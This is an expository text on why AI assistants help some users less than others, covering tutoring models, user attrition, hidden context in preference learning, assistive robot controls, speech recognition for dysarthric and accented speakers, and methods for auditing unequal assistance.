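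The researchers also tried the program on learners with an 18% chance of learning from each exercise, a type that was not on its list. With one skill, it taught 98.8% of them, about as many as a program with the correct model. With 20 skills, it used fewer exercises than the correct model and taught 94.2% of them, compared with 97.8%, probably because it became increasingly certain that these students were fast learners. This is a danger when no type on the list fits the user. The 20-skill result with slow and fast learners also depends on each student learning every skill at the same rate, but a real student may be quick at algebra and slow at geometry.

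### Equal predictions and unequal teaching

Developers often judge tutoring models by how well they predict a student's next answer. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

In a separate test, Tschiatschek and colleagues showed that a model with nearly equal AUCs for two groups can still lead to very unequal learning when it is used to teach them. They simulated one group that learned slowly and guessed correctly 40% of the time, and another that learned quickly and guessed correctly 20% of the time. They chose a model with an AUC of 0.672 for the first group and 0.673 for the second. When a program used this model to teach 20 skills, the first group learned 28.7% of them and the second 74.7%.

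Under the model, students had a 65% chance of learning from each exercise and seldom guessed correctly. The program therefore stopped after 61 exercises for the first group and 64 for the second, or about three per skill. With the correct model for each group, it would have given them 308 and 105 exercises, and both groups would have learned about 96% of the skills. The AUC did not reveal the problem because it measures only whether the scores put answers in the right order. A program that decides when to stop teaching also needs the scores to be at the right level. This model was chosen to make the point, so the example does not show how often such large differences arise in practice.

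Improving the average prediction does not necessarily reduce the gap either. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four neural knowledge-tracing models on 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions. All four predicted less accurately for students from poorer families, identified by their eligibility for free school meals or similar support. The most accurate model had the largest gap, with an AUC 2.3 points lower for these students, against 1.8 points for the other three. It was the only one that estimated the difficulty of each question. When the researchers removed that feature, the extra accuracy and extra gap both disappeared.

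The poorer students probably still got better predictions from the most accurate model, because its overall AUC was at least four points higher and the gap grew by only half a point. So the feature seems to have helped both groups, but the better-off students slightly more. Dang and colleagues did not test whether these differences affected what the students learned.

### Users who leave

Poor service can also change who uses an assistant, and so the data developers have for the next version. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled this with a simple rule. The number of users of a given type in the next round is

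next users = current users × share who stay + new users

Users of a given type are less likely to stay when the assistant makes more mistakes with them. Suppose the assistant from the two-goal example gains 900 experts and 100 novices every month, and each user's chance of staying another month equals the assistant's chance of picking the right goal for them. Then 5% of experts and 35% of novices leave each month. The numbers level off at 18,000 experts and about 286 novices, and the novices' share of users falls from 10% to 1.6%. Overall accuracy rises from 92% to 94.5%, although the assistant is no more accurate for either group. A developer who retrained the assistant on these users would give novices less than a sixth of their original weight.

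A gap can develop even between groups that start equal in size and equally well served. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups each gained 1,000 new users per round, and one simple classifier served both about equally well at first. Chance differences in accuracy then led slightly more users from one group to leave. The next version of the classifier fitted the other group a little better, which drove away more users from the first. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The researchers proved that an equal start is unstable if improving service for one group worsens it enough for the other and users are sensitive enough to bad service.

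The researchers also built ten autocomplete systems using different training methods and different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowdworkers each used one system to copy ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the number of users would change over time. With ordinary training, about 70% of the African-American English users stayed each round, compared with 85% under a method that protects the worst-served users.

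None of these people left, and they were copying tweets the researchers had assigned, not writing their own. The model also leaves out two things that matter especially for beginners. Novices become experts with practice, so a shrinking share of novices can mean that an assistant is teaching them well. And someone whose employer requires a program may keep using it however badly it works for them.

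### Hidden differences in preference learning

Chatbot developers also combine data from many people in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model whose scores predict which of two answers people prefer. The usual formula is noisy choice with β = 1, applied to two options. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out in a review of the underlying statistics that this formula assumes everyone has the same preferences.

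Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on something missing from its input, such as their skill. They call this missing information hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the other answers.

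Suppose 60% of users are experts and 40% are novices, and a chatbot can give three kinds of answer. Users always choose the answer worth more to them.

| Answer | Value to an expert | Value to a novice | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Brief, with an example | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Step by step | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The brief answer with an example has by far the highest average value and suits everyone almost perfectly. But the reward model scores the plain brief answer highest, because 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, so an expert's preference counts as much as a novice's, even though experts lose only one point if they get the example and novices lose nine if they don't.

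Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which saves the majority a little time but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford university. Maximizing the average value to users would have favoured mentioning the grant, so the harm comes from ignoring how strong people's preferences are, not from averaging itself.

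Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ranking answers by Borda count matches ranking them by average value if the hidden differences act like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. Differences in skill are unlikely to meet this condition, because they affect some answers much more than others. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however much data it has. Asking people to rate how valuable each answer is would supply the missing information, but it would also give more weight to people with extreme preferences, which can be dangerous.

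In their experiments, the hidden differences were in the instructions people received, not in the people themselves. Some raters in a public dataset were asked to choose the more helpful of two answers, and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on these choices and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the choices about harm preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the choices about helpfulness. A model trained on both sets, without labels to tell them apart, did so for 25.1%.

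People who choose inconsistently have less influence on the reward model than their numbers suggest. Suppose experts prefer brief answers and pick them 95% of the time, while novices prefer detailed answers but pick them only 65% of the time. If the groups are the same size, people choose the brief answer in 65% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks it higher. The detailed answer ranks higher only if more than three quarters of users are novices, so even a majority of novices can be outweighed by a smaller group of experts who choose more consistently.

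*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes variants that estimate a separate β for each person, which helps when people want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they choose it. But if the model still assumes one shared set of preferences, it will treat someone who often disagrees with the majority as unreliable and give their choices even less weight. Modelling the different preferences directly avoids this. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) tested such a method on three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length answers. When the method had access to the preferences of all three types, it chose the answer with the highest average value in 368 more test cases than standard training did, an improvement of 4.3%.

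## Users whose actions are hard to interpret

Some users get worse help than others, even from an assistant that gives every group equal weight and knows how skilled each person is, because their actions reveal less about what they want. An accountant with twenty years of Excel experience may control it through a single switch, using software that highlights one item after another until she presses. She knows every command she needs, but a press carries little information, and one that comes slightly late selects the wrong item. A beginner who types "how do I add up a column?" into the help box makes the goal obvious, despite knowing much less about Excel.

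A user's actions can be hard to interpret even when the user belongs to a large group. When two common spreadsheet tasks begin with the same commands, more data about the people who do them will not help the assistant tell the tasks apart any sooner.

### The cost in delay

Suppose the expert in the two-goal example uses a switch that records the wrong action one time in three. The recorded action then fits her goal only 65% of the time (0.95 × 2/3 + 0.05 × 1/3), which is the novice's rate. Even if the assistant already knows her skill and the switch's error rate, she waits as long for help as a novice does, about 11 actions on average. An expert with an ordinary mouse gets help after one action, and that help is right 95% of the time.

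Some users at 65% wait much longer than average for help. About half get it within eight actions, but roughly one in nine is still waiting after twenty. If the task takes only twelve actions by hand, help comes too late to save any work for 38% of them. Leaving aside wrong help, users at 65% save an average of 3.4 actions each, while the expert with a mouse saves 11.

The assistant could act sooner, but its help would be less reliable. These are the results for a user whose recorded actions fit the goal 65% of the time:

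| Lead the assistant waits for | Average actions before help | Right goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 78% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 86% |
| 4 | 11.3 | 92% |
| 5 | 15.2 | 96% |

A user whose actions are hard to interpret gets less help than an expert does, whether the user or the assistant leads. The assistant's model of this user is already correct, so a better estimate of the user's type cannot close the gap. Closing it requires either clearer signals from the user or help that does not depend on guessing the goal.

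The delay grows steeply as actions become less informative. If the recorded actions fit the goal 55% of the time, the assistant needs a lead of 11, which takes about 88 actions on average.

### Robot arms and limited controls

People with paralysis or other severe motor impairments can use a robot arm to pick up a cup or open a drawer. A typical arm can move in three directions and turn in three ways, but most controls handle only one or two of these at a time. A head array has switches in a headrest, and a sip-and-puff device responds to breaths through a tube. With either, the user has to keep switching modes to choose which movement to control. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) point out that people with greater impairments have fewer controls they can use. The assistant therefore often gets the least information about the goals of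 the people who need the most help.

A user who makes no mistakes can still be hard to interpret if their controls are limited. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm that compares the user's command with the movement the robot would make itself for each possible goal. The closer the two directions are, the more likely it considers that goal. Suppose one cup is diagonally ahead to the left and another diagonally ahead to the right. A joystick user who wants the left cup pushes diagonally towards it, which immediately distinguishes it from the right cup. Someone who can control only one direction at a time may go forward first, which fits both cups equally, so the robot can't tell which one they want until they turn left halfway through the journey.

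The robot built by Fu and colleagues starts to help when it assigns more than 80% probability to a goal, and then contributes a tenth of the movement. With that threshold in the two-goal example, the expert would still get help after one action, but the user at 65% would wait about seven actions. With five objects on the table, Gopinath and Argall's robot starts to help at 24% probability and supplies 70% of the movement once the probability reaches 28%. This shortens the wait, but at 28% the robot is, by its own estimate, probably heading for the wrong object.

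Gopinath and Argall also tried to make the user's movements more informative. When the user presses a request button, their robot calculates how movement in each mode would change each goal's probability, then switches to the mode that would best distinguish the goals. In the example with two cups, it would choose sideways movement. Researchers call this inverse legibility because the robot helps the person act legibly.

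Eight people tried the system with a joystick and a head array. With the head array, they pressed significantly fewer buttons than when they made every mode change themselves. With the joystick, they changed modes less often, but pressing the request button cancelled out the reduction. The system did not make them significantly faster with either control. They completed 148 of 160 trials with it and 94 of 96 without it.

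Neither paper reports that any participants had disabilities. Fu and colleagues recruited 12 people with an average age of 22 from a university campus, all of whom used a joystick. The robot reduced the time they spent operating the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred it to the alternatives, but this does not show how well it would interpret input from a head array. Researchers can recruit participants with disabilities. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) reports that, over four days at a rehabilitation trade fair, 24 people with a variety of motor impairments or related disabilities tried a robot arm controlled by head movements.

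*Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) compares eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without. They used a robot arm for everyday tasks such as pouring cereal, controlling it with a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff device. How often people changed modes and how smoothly they gave commands depended strongly on the device, and hardly at all on whether they had an injury. This suggests that the control device causes much of the difficulty in interpreting these users' actions.

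However, the same signals were weaker evidence of trouble for the injured participants. The number of mode changes correlated at 0.49 with how difficult uninjured people said the task was, but at only 0.26 for injured people. An assistant that offers help after frequent mode changes would therefore judge the injured group's needs less accurately. The groups also differed in average age (45 and 27), so injury may not explain the whole difference.

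### Speech recognition

Speech provides much more data on legibility, because researchers can count the words a program gets wrong. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text.

Speech recognition error rates rise sharply with dysarthria, a group of disorders in which nervous system damage makes speech slurred, slow or imprecise. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial systems in September 2025 with recordings of eight people. The leading systems had error rates of about 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, and the best system had a rate of about 18% for moderate dysarthria. For severe dysarthria, every system had an error rate above 51%.

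Whether a speaker is hard to understand depends partly on the system. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 107 people reading the same passage aloud and in a whisper. Zoom's recognizer and Google's Gemini both had an error rate of 0.9% on the normal readings. On the whispered ones, Zoom's rate rose to 25.0%, mostly because it left words out, while Gemini's rose only to 1.1%.

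Some people cannot simply speak up. Parkinson's disease, for example, often makes the voice breathy or even whispered, as Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) note in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*. They ran a competition to improve recognition of impaired speech, using recordings of more than 500 people. An existing model, Whisper large-v2, had an error rate of 17.82% on the final test. The winning team achieved 8.11%, mainly by further training a different existing model on the recordings.

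People with Parkinson's supplied 73% of the recorded speech in the training data, but people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), another disease that affects speech, benefited more. The original model had been about equally accurate for both groups. The five best programs had an average error rate of 10.06% for people with Parkinson's and 7.36% for people with ALS. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the speakers with ALS may have varied less, although the final test included only 50 people in all.

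Dialect and accent also affect recognition, and again error rates do not simply follow group size. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, an open model, had an error rate of 2.8% for White speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 9.4% for White speakers, 10.2% for Black speakers, and 3.3% for Asian speakers. Moving from Whisper medium to the larger large-v3 lowered the error rate for US accents from 8.8% to 7.5% but raised it for Indian accents from 13.2% to 19.0%.

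*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also found gaps between ethnic groups in commercial systems from 2022. The average error rate was 15% for White speakers and 20% to 23% for African American, Chicanx and Yakama speakers, based on 16 people reading lists of words.

Every system that Mansoor and colleagues tested in October and November 2026 did poorly on Emirati Arabic, with error rates from 48.8% to 61.8%. Most of the systems stayed below 10% on European languages. The test used only 20 clips, and the dialect has no standard spelling, so some of the apparent errors may be acceptable spellings.

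With stuttered speech, researchers also have to decide what counts as an error. If someone says "I I want to go", a speech therapist may need both instances of "I", but an assistant needs only the intended sentence. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 models against both kinds of transcript. NVIDIA's Canary model was best at recovering the intended words, with an error rate of 13.85%. The model that best recorded every repetition came fifth on intended words, with an error rate of 27.43%. An assistant's developers could therefore choose the wrong model if they relied on a test designed for therapists.

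Word error rate does not measure how well an assistant understands a request, even when it is calculated against a correct transcript. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, one program changed "how do you spell exercise" to "how do you feel exercise", and another changed it to "how to spell exercise". Only the second version keeps the user's goal, although its error rate is 40% and the first version's is 20%.

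Knowing what people are likely to ask can compensate for unclear speech. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that, for people with the most severe dysarthria, the error rate was 30.51% on spontaneous speech but only 7.92% on commands for digital assistants. So a system that works well for turning on the lights may still fail when the same person describes an unusual problem.

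### Fitting the interface to the person

A designer can also make a person's actions clearer by changing the interface. In 2008 Krzysztof Gajos, Jacob Wobbrock and Daniel Weld tested a program that measured how well each person could point, drag and click, then generated an interface to suit those abilities. Someone who often missed small buttons might get larger ones. Participants with motor impairments worked 26% faster and made 73% fewer errors with these interfaces than with the manufacturers' defaults. The program did not need a diagnosis of their impairments. Wobbrock and colleagues later called this approach ability-based design.

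Clearer actions also help an assistant infer goals. In the two-goal example, suppose larger buttons raise the share of recorded actions that fit the user's goal from 65% to 85%. A lead of two is then enough to pass the threshold. The average wait falls from about 11 actions to fewer than three, and the assistant helps with the right goal 97% of the time.

If the control cannot change, the assistant can learn how a particular person uses it. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, did this for a sip-and-puff device that recognizes hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs. Two of these breaths change modes and the other two move the robot. Their method separates the breath the person meant to produce from the one the device recorded:

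P(*a* | *m*) ∝ P(*a*) × Σᵢ P(*m* | *i*) × P(*i* | *a*)

Here *a* is the robot action the person wants, *i* is the intended breath and *m* is the recorded breath. Each person's probabilities come from two short tests. In the first, the person sees a robot action and selects the matching breath, which shows how well they have learned the controls. In the second, they see an instruction such as "soft puff" and try to produce it, which shows how reliably they can operate the device. Unlike a list of capabilities, these probabilities account for someone who can produce a hard puff but sometimes fails.

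Suppose a user intends hard and soft puffs equally often, but 60% of the hard puffs come out soft, while soft puffs never come out hard. An assistant that uses only the overall error rate of 30% gives every recorded puff a 70% chance of being what the user intended. An assistant that uses the personal model gives a recorded hard puff a 100% chance and a recorded soft puff about a 63% chance. It can therefore act on the hard puff immediately and be more careful with the soft one.

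In the study by Gopinath and colleagues, the assistant either blocked a command that it classified as unintended or replaced it with its best estimate of what the person meant. Ten people steering a simulated robot finished significantly faster, changed modes less often and felt less frustrated with the assistant than without it. The robot had to follow set paths, so the assistant could use the route to determine which commands made sense. It would have less information if it also had to infer where the person wanted to go.

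### The outlier problem

Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher then at IBM, and Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, have explained why adding a "disabled" type to an assistant's list of users is not enough to serve disabled people well. Disabled people differ from one another as well as from the majority, so many remain outliers within any group a designer defines.

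Someone with a tremor may need large buttons, while someone with weak muscles may have precise control over a short distance and need small buttons close together. A compromise between the two layouts could suit each person less well than a layout made for them. In the study by Nejati Javaremi and Argall, one participant with a spinal cord injury could not use the joystick and another could not use the head array, so the group could not even share one type of control.

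Even a narrower label, such as "severe dysarthria", may not be enough. In Alsayegh and Masood's study, error rates averaged across the eight systems ranged from 49.3% to 77.5% among the four speakers with severe dysarthria, though some of this variation may be due to differences in what they said. The researchers also told some of the models to expect dysarthric speech and transcribe it word for word. For severe dysarthria, this lowered GPT-4o's error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because the model stopped switching to other languages. But such instructions could increase errors on milder dysarthria, most clearly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program that applies one setting to everyone labelled "dysarthric" could therefore make recognition worse for some of them.

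The two-goal example shows how an average can mislead. Suppose half of all switch users have recorded actions that fit their goals 95% of the time, and the other half have actions that fit 55% of the time. A designer adds one "switch user" type with the average, 75%. The assistant then acts as soon as one goal leads by two actions, because it calculates a 90% chance of being right. For the first group it is right 99.7% of the time, but those users wait about twice as long as they need to. For the second group it is right only 60% of the time, although it still calculates a 90% chance.

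More data about a category can make the mistake worse. Treviranus describes testing programs for self-driving cars with a simulation of a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The programs would have driven into her at a crossing. After training on more examples of people in wheelchairs, they made the same mistake with greater confidence, because most people in wheelchairs move in the direction they face.

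Measuring each person separately avoids relying on a group average, but it takes time and effort. Even a short calibration test can exhaust someone who finds every breath or button press difficult, and its results may be out of date later in the day. Nejati Javaremi and Argall note that pain and fatigue can change, within hours, how much help a person needs.

### Who makes the effort

Users can learn to make their goals clearer. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example with paperclips and staples, a person gives up a little value to show the robot what they want and gains much more in return. Users can also make their goals clearer through a limited interface. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes a robot arm with a separate code for each mode, such as three sips in a row, so a user who knows the code can select a mode directly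 instead of waiting for it to come up on the screen. Learning the controls well also makes an assistant more useful. In simulations, Gopinath and colleagues found that their assistant's corrections helped less when users were unsure which breath produced which action.

The people who would have to learn new signals are often the ones who find signalling hardest. Eight healthy people aged 23 to 33 tested the sip-and-puff codes, so the study does not show how tiring the codes would be for someone who has trouble controlling their breath. Someone with severe dysarthria may be unable to speak more clearly.

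Even people who can change how they speak may find it a burden. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of less widely recognized varieties of English in four parts of the United States. When a voice system failed to understand them, 83% said they repeated themselves, and half said they stopped using the technology. At the three sites where the survey offered these options, 73% said they spoke louder and 71% that they slowed down. One participant from Atlanta, who had learned to adjust their dialect for such systems, said, "I wish I could just speak normally." Mainstream speakers also repeat themselves at times, and the survey did not include them for comparison, so it does not show how much more effort its participants had to make.

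An assistant's accuracy figures do not show these burdens. If someone has to repeat a request three times in an unnatural voice before the system recognizes it, a developer who looks only at the last attempt will count a success. Someone who gives up disappears from the data, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' model of users who leave.

Developers can sometimes remove the need for this effort with a small change. In the main test by Mansoor and colleagues, one system, Qwen, left out 32.2% of the words in 16 whispered messages. A separate program that detects when someone is talking had filtered out much of that speech before it reached the model. When the researchers made this program less strict, the share of missing words fell to 5.7%, without increasing errors on normal speech or requiring the speaker to change anything.

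## Measuring whether help is unequal

A developer who suspects that an assistant helps some users less than others must first decide what to measure. Four measures are useful for each user type:

- The final result is what users achieve with the assistant, such as a test score or the share of tasks they finish.
- The assistance gain is that result minus the result the same users get without the assistant.
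- The shortfall is the best result attainable with users of that type, minus the result this assistant achieves.
- The user's cost is the time and the number of corrections that the result takes.

The measures can disagree about the same assistant, as these invented figures show:

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the assistant | 90 | 50 |
| Score with the assistant | 95 | 65 |
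| Best attainable score | 97 | 90 |
| Assistance gain | 5 | 15 |
| Shortfall | 2 | 25 |
| Minutes without the assistant | 8 | 10 |
| Minutes with the assistant | 6 | 14 |
| Corrections to the assistant | 1 | 5 |

The assistant raises novices' scores by 15 points and experts' by 5, which narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 30. But novices could have gained 40 points and experts only 7, so novices fall 25 points short of what was possible and experts fall 2 short. Experts also finish two minutes sooner, while novices take four minutes longer and correct the assistant five times.

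Measuring how long users wait for help can also reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the results. In the two-goal example, experts outnumbered by novices nearly always got the right help, but only after a long wait.

The shortfall is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody knows the best attainable result with real people. In simulations, researchers can estimate it by building an assistant for one type of partner. In the chess experiments, the agent built for the stronger teammate had a shortfall of at least 11.5 points with the weaker one. With real users, a skilled human helper's results can provide a similar lower limit. If a good tutor brings novices to 90, an assistant that brings them to 65 has a shortfall of at least 25. Prediction accuracy cannot replace these measures, because a tutoring model can predict two groups equally well and still teach one far less.

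### Deciding who is a novice

Most programs have no record of how skilled their users are, so an auditor may have to infer it. Even a fairly accurate guess can hide much of the gap in success rates between experts and novices. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are experts, and an assistant succeeds with 90% of experts and 60% of novices. A classifier that labels 90% of each group correctly will label 180 people as novices, but half of them will be experts, so the success rate for "novices" will appear to be 75%. The rate for "experts" will stay at about 90%, so the measured gap will be about 15 points instead of 30.

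Auditors who infer people's race from clues such as surname and address have the same problem. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that estimated gaps shrink towards the majority even when the inferred labels are mostly accurate. In an example from *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022), the measured disparity was 0.02 when the true one was above 0.10. Audits can also overestimate disparities, which *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) traces to assigning people to a group once their estimated probability of belonging to it passes a threshold. Kallus, Mao and Zhou proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) that even adding a second dataset that links the clues to group membership is generally not enough to determine the size of the gap.

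Using the assistant's own estimate of skill is riskier still, because the assistant may base that estimate on how well the session went. Suppose an assistant succeeds with 80% of its 1,000 users, regardless of their skill. It labels as novices 40% of the users it fails and 5% of the users it helps successfully. The success rate is then 33% for the 120 people labeled novices and 86% for everyone else. The audit would show a gap of 53 points where none exists. A short quiz before people use the assistant avoids this, as does a set of practice tasks with known goals.

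### Comparing like with like

Experts and novices also bring different tasks. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 95% of experts' easy tasks and 60% of their hard ones, compared with 90% and 50% for novices. If 80% of the experts' tasks are hard and 80% of the novices' are easy, the overall success rate is 67% for experts and 82% for novices. The assistant serves novices worse on both kinds of task, but the overall rates make it seem that they get better help.

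Anthropic (2026) reports from real usage data that experienced users of its chatbot Claude attempt higher-value tasks and succeed more often. According to The Decoder, the difference in success was about 5 percentage points before controls, 3 after controlling for the task, and 4 with further controls. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so these figures also depend on the system under test.

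In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) developed a way to compare how well Microsoft's search engine, Bing, satisfied different groups on similar searches. They studied 32 million views of results pages by 4 million people in the United States who gave their age and gender when they registered. Older users scored better than younger ones on four measures of satisfaction, including how rarely people reworded a query. But 30% of older users' queries, compared with 13% of younger users', were for a particular website, which is usually an easy search.

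The researchers then kept only searches for particular websites in which people of all ages had typed the same query, seen the same first eight results and settled on the same result. Most of the difference in scores between age groups disappeared. Men and women had similar scores before and after the matching.

Matching makes the comparison fairer but covers much less of what people do. Only 1.2 million of the 32 million page views remained after matching, mostly for popular queries. Matching also kept only searches that ended with a successful click on the usual result, so it could not show whether one age group failed more often. An audit of an assistant could match users by task and starting point, but it should include failed attempts.

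Mehrotra and colleagues also used a statistical model that controlled for the topic and difficulty of each query but not for what the person wanted. It covered a much wider range of searches, and scores were still slightly better for older users. On one of the measures, the difference was larger for hard queries. In a third method, the researchers compared pairs of searches for the same query and counted only differences too large for ordinary differences in habits to explain. The results again slightly favored older users. A competing search engine showed the same pattern, so the researchers suspected that the remaining difference reflected something about the users rather than the quality of the results.

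The researchers discarded people whose search history suggested a different age or gender from the one they had stated. This removed false entries, but it probably also removed people who search unlike others of their age, which is a drawback for anyone interested in unusual users.

### Ratings and people who leave

Satisfaction is hard to compare between groups because the same signal can mean different things. Search engines often treat a click as successful if the person stays on the page for more than 30 seconds. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a slow reader may stay that long on a useless page. An assistant that used this rule could count a struggling beginner as a satisfied one.

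Asking people directly does not remove the problem. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected conversations with 28 chatbot models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited from 22 demographic groups. Age was the main source of disagreement, and a model's rank could change substantially from one age group to another. This may mean that the model serves one group worse, or that the groups value different things. Answers also depended on the question. People called a tie in 10% of comparisons when they chose an overall winner, but in 65% when they judged trust, ethics and safety.

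A novice may also rate a wrong answer highly because they cannot tell it is wrong. Comparing each person's ratings of two assistants cancels out a general tendency to rate generously, but it does not correct this error. To correct it, an auditor needs an independent check of the result.

Automatic checks can also be wrong. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people playing customers asked an AI agent to complete 165 airline and retail tasks. An automatic test compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Users considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this test, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. One reason for the disagreement is that the test does not distinguish correct refusals of requests that company policy forbids from other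 outcomes.

People who get poor help may leave before anyone surveys them. Suppose an assistant succeeds with 900 of 1,000 experts and 600 of 1,000 novices, and three quarters of the people it fails stop using it. A survey of the remaining users would show success rates of 97% and 86%, so the gap would appear to be 12 points instead of 30. Evaluators can avoid this error by counting everyone who started and recording an abandoned task as an outcome.

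### Changing only the user's name

Researchers can avoid differences in tasks by giving a chatbot the same message and changing only what it knows about the user. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT, which can store a user's name from earlier conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) generated answers to real users' opening messages under names associated with different genders and racial groups. They call fairness towards the chatbot's user "first-person fairness", as distinct from fairness towards people the chatbot is asked to judge, such as job applicants.

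Another language model compared the answers, and there were no statistically significant differences in quality, including accuracy and clarity, between genders or racial groups. The model also checked for harmful stereotypes, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some pairs look stereotyped by chance. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the rate of the reverse pattern, such as suggesting medicine to Mary. The remaining rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on randomly chosen messages but higher on open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

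The judging model's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated with people's ratings at 0.86, but the correlation was only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. The model rated the answer to the woman as using simpler language in 52.1% of pairs. Its ratings of simplicity correlated with people's at 0.48, so this small difference is weak evidence.

The method isolates the effect of a name, but most evidence of skill is in the message itself. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses differences in how groups write and what they ask about. It also covered only English and did not consider age or social class. A researcher could repeat the test with "I am a beginner" added to a user's profile, but this would still miss that real beginners often ask different questions.

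When two users differ only in their names, a fair assistant usually gives them equally good answers of the same kind to the same question. A novice and an expert may need different answers, and identical ones could leave the novice much further short of their goal. A test of fairness across skill levels therefore has to measure what each user achieves with the answer.

### How many people a test needs

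Small groups are hard to study because chance has a large effect on their results. If an assistant succeeds with a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of another, the number of people a study needs in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With a factor of 7.84, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For success rates of 90% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people per group.

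If only 5% of users are novices, a random sample needs about 4,000 people to include 200 of them. Having 3,800 experts makes the estimate of the experts' success rate more precise, so a sample of 2,600 with about 130 novices could be enough if the novices have the lower success rate. Recruiting 200 people from each group would require only 400 in total, but the researchers would have to identify the novices beforehand.

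Detecting smaller gaps takes far more people. Distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 680 people per group, or 13,600 randomly chosen users if novices make up 5%. Comparing how much each group gains from the assistant is also harder, because each gain is a difference between two uncertain results. If different people work with and without the assistant, detecting a ten-point difference in gains takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a ten-point difference in results. Testing each person both ways reduces this number, though practice on the first task may improve performance on the second.

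Many of the studies of real users described so far had between 8 and 40 participants. With 40 people in each group and one task per person, a study can reliably detect only a very large gap, such as success rates of 90% and 65%.

### Language models as stand-ins for users

Real beginners are expensive to recruit, so developers often use a language model to simulate the user. The model can complete thousands of tasks overnight, and developers can prompt it to act as a novice, a pensioner or an impatient customer. Several 2026 studies compared these simulated users with real people.

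Skill is the hardest trait for a model to imitate, because the model has already learned what a beginner has not. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot genuinely "unknow" a method it has learned, even when instructed to act like a novice. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this with reading exercises that Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had completed. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. Six language models, told to answer like a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

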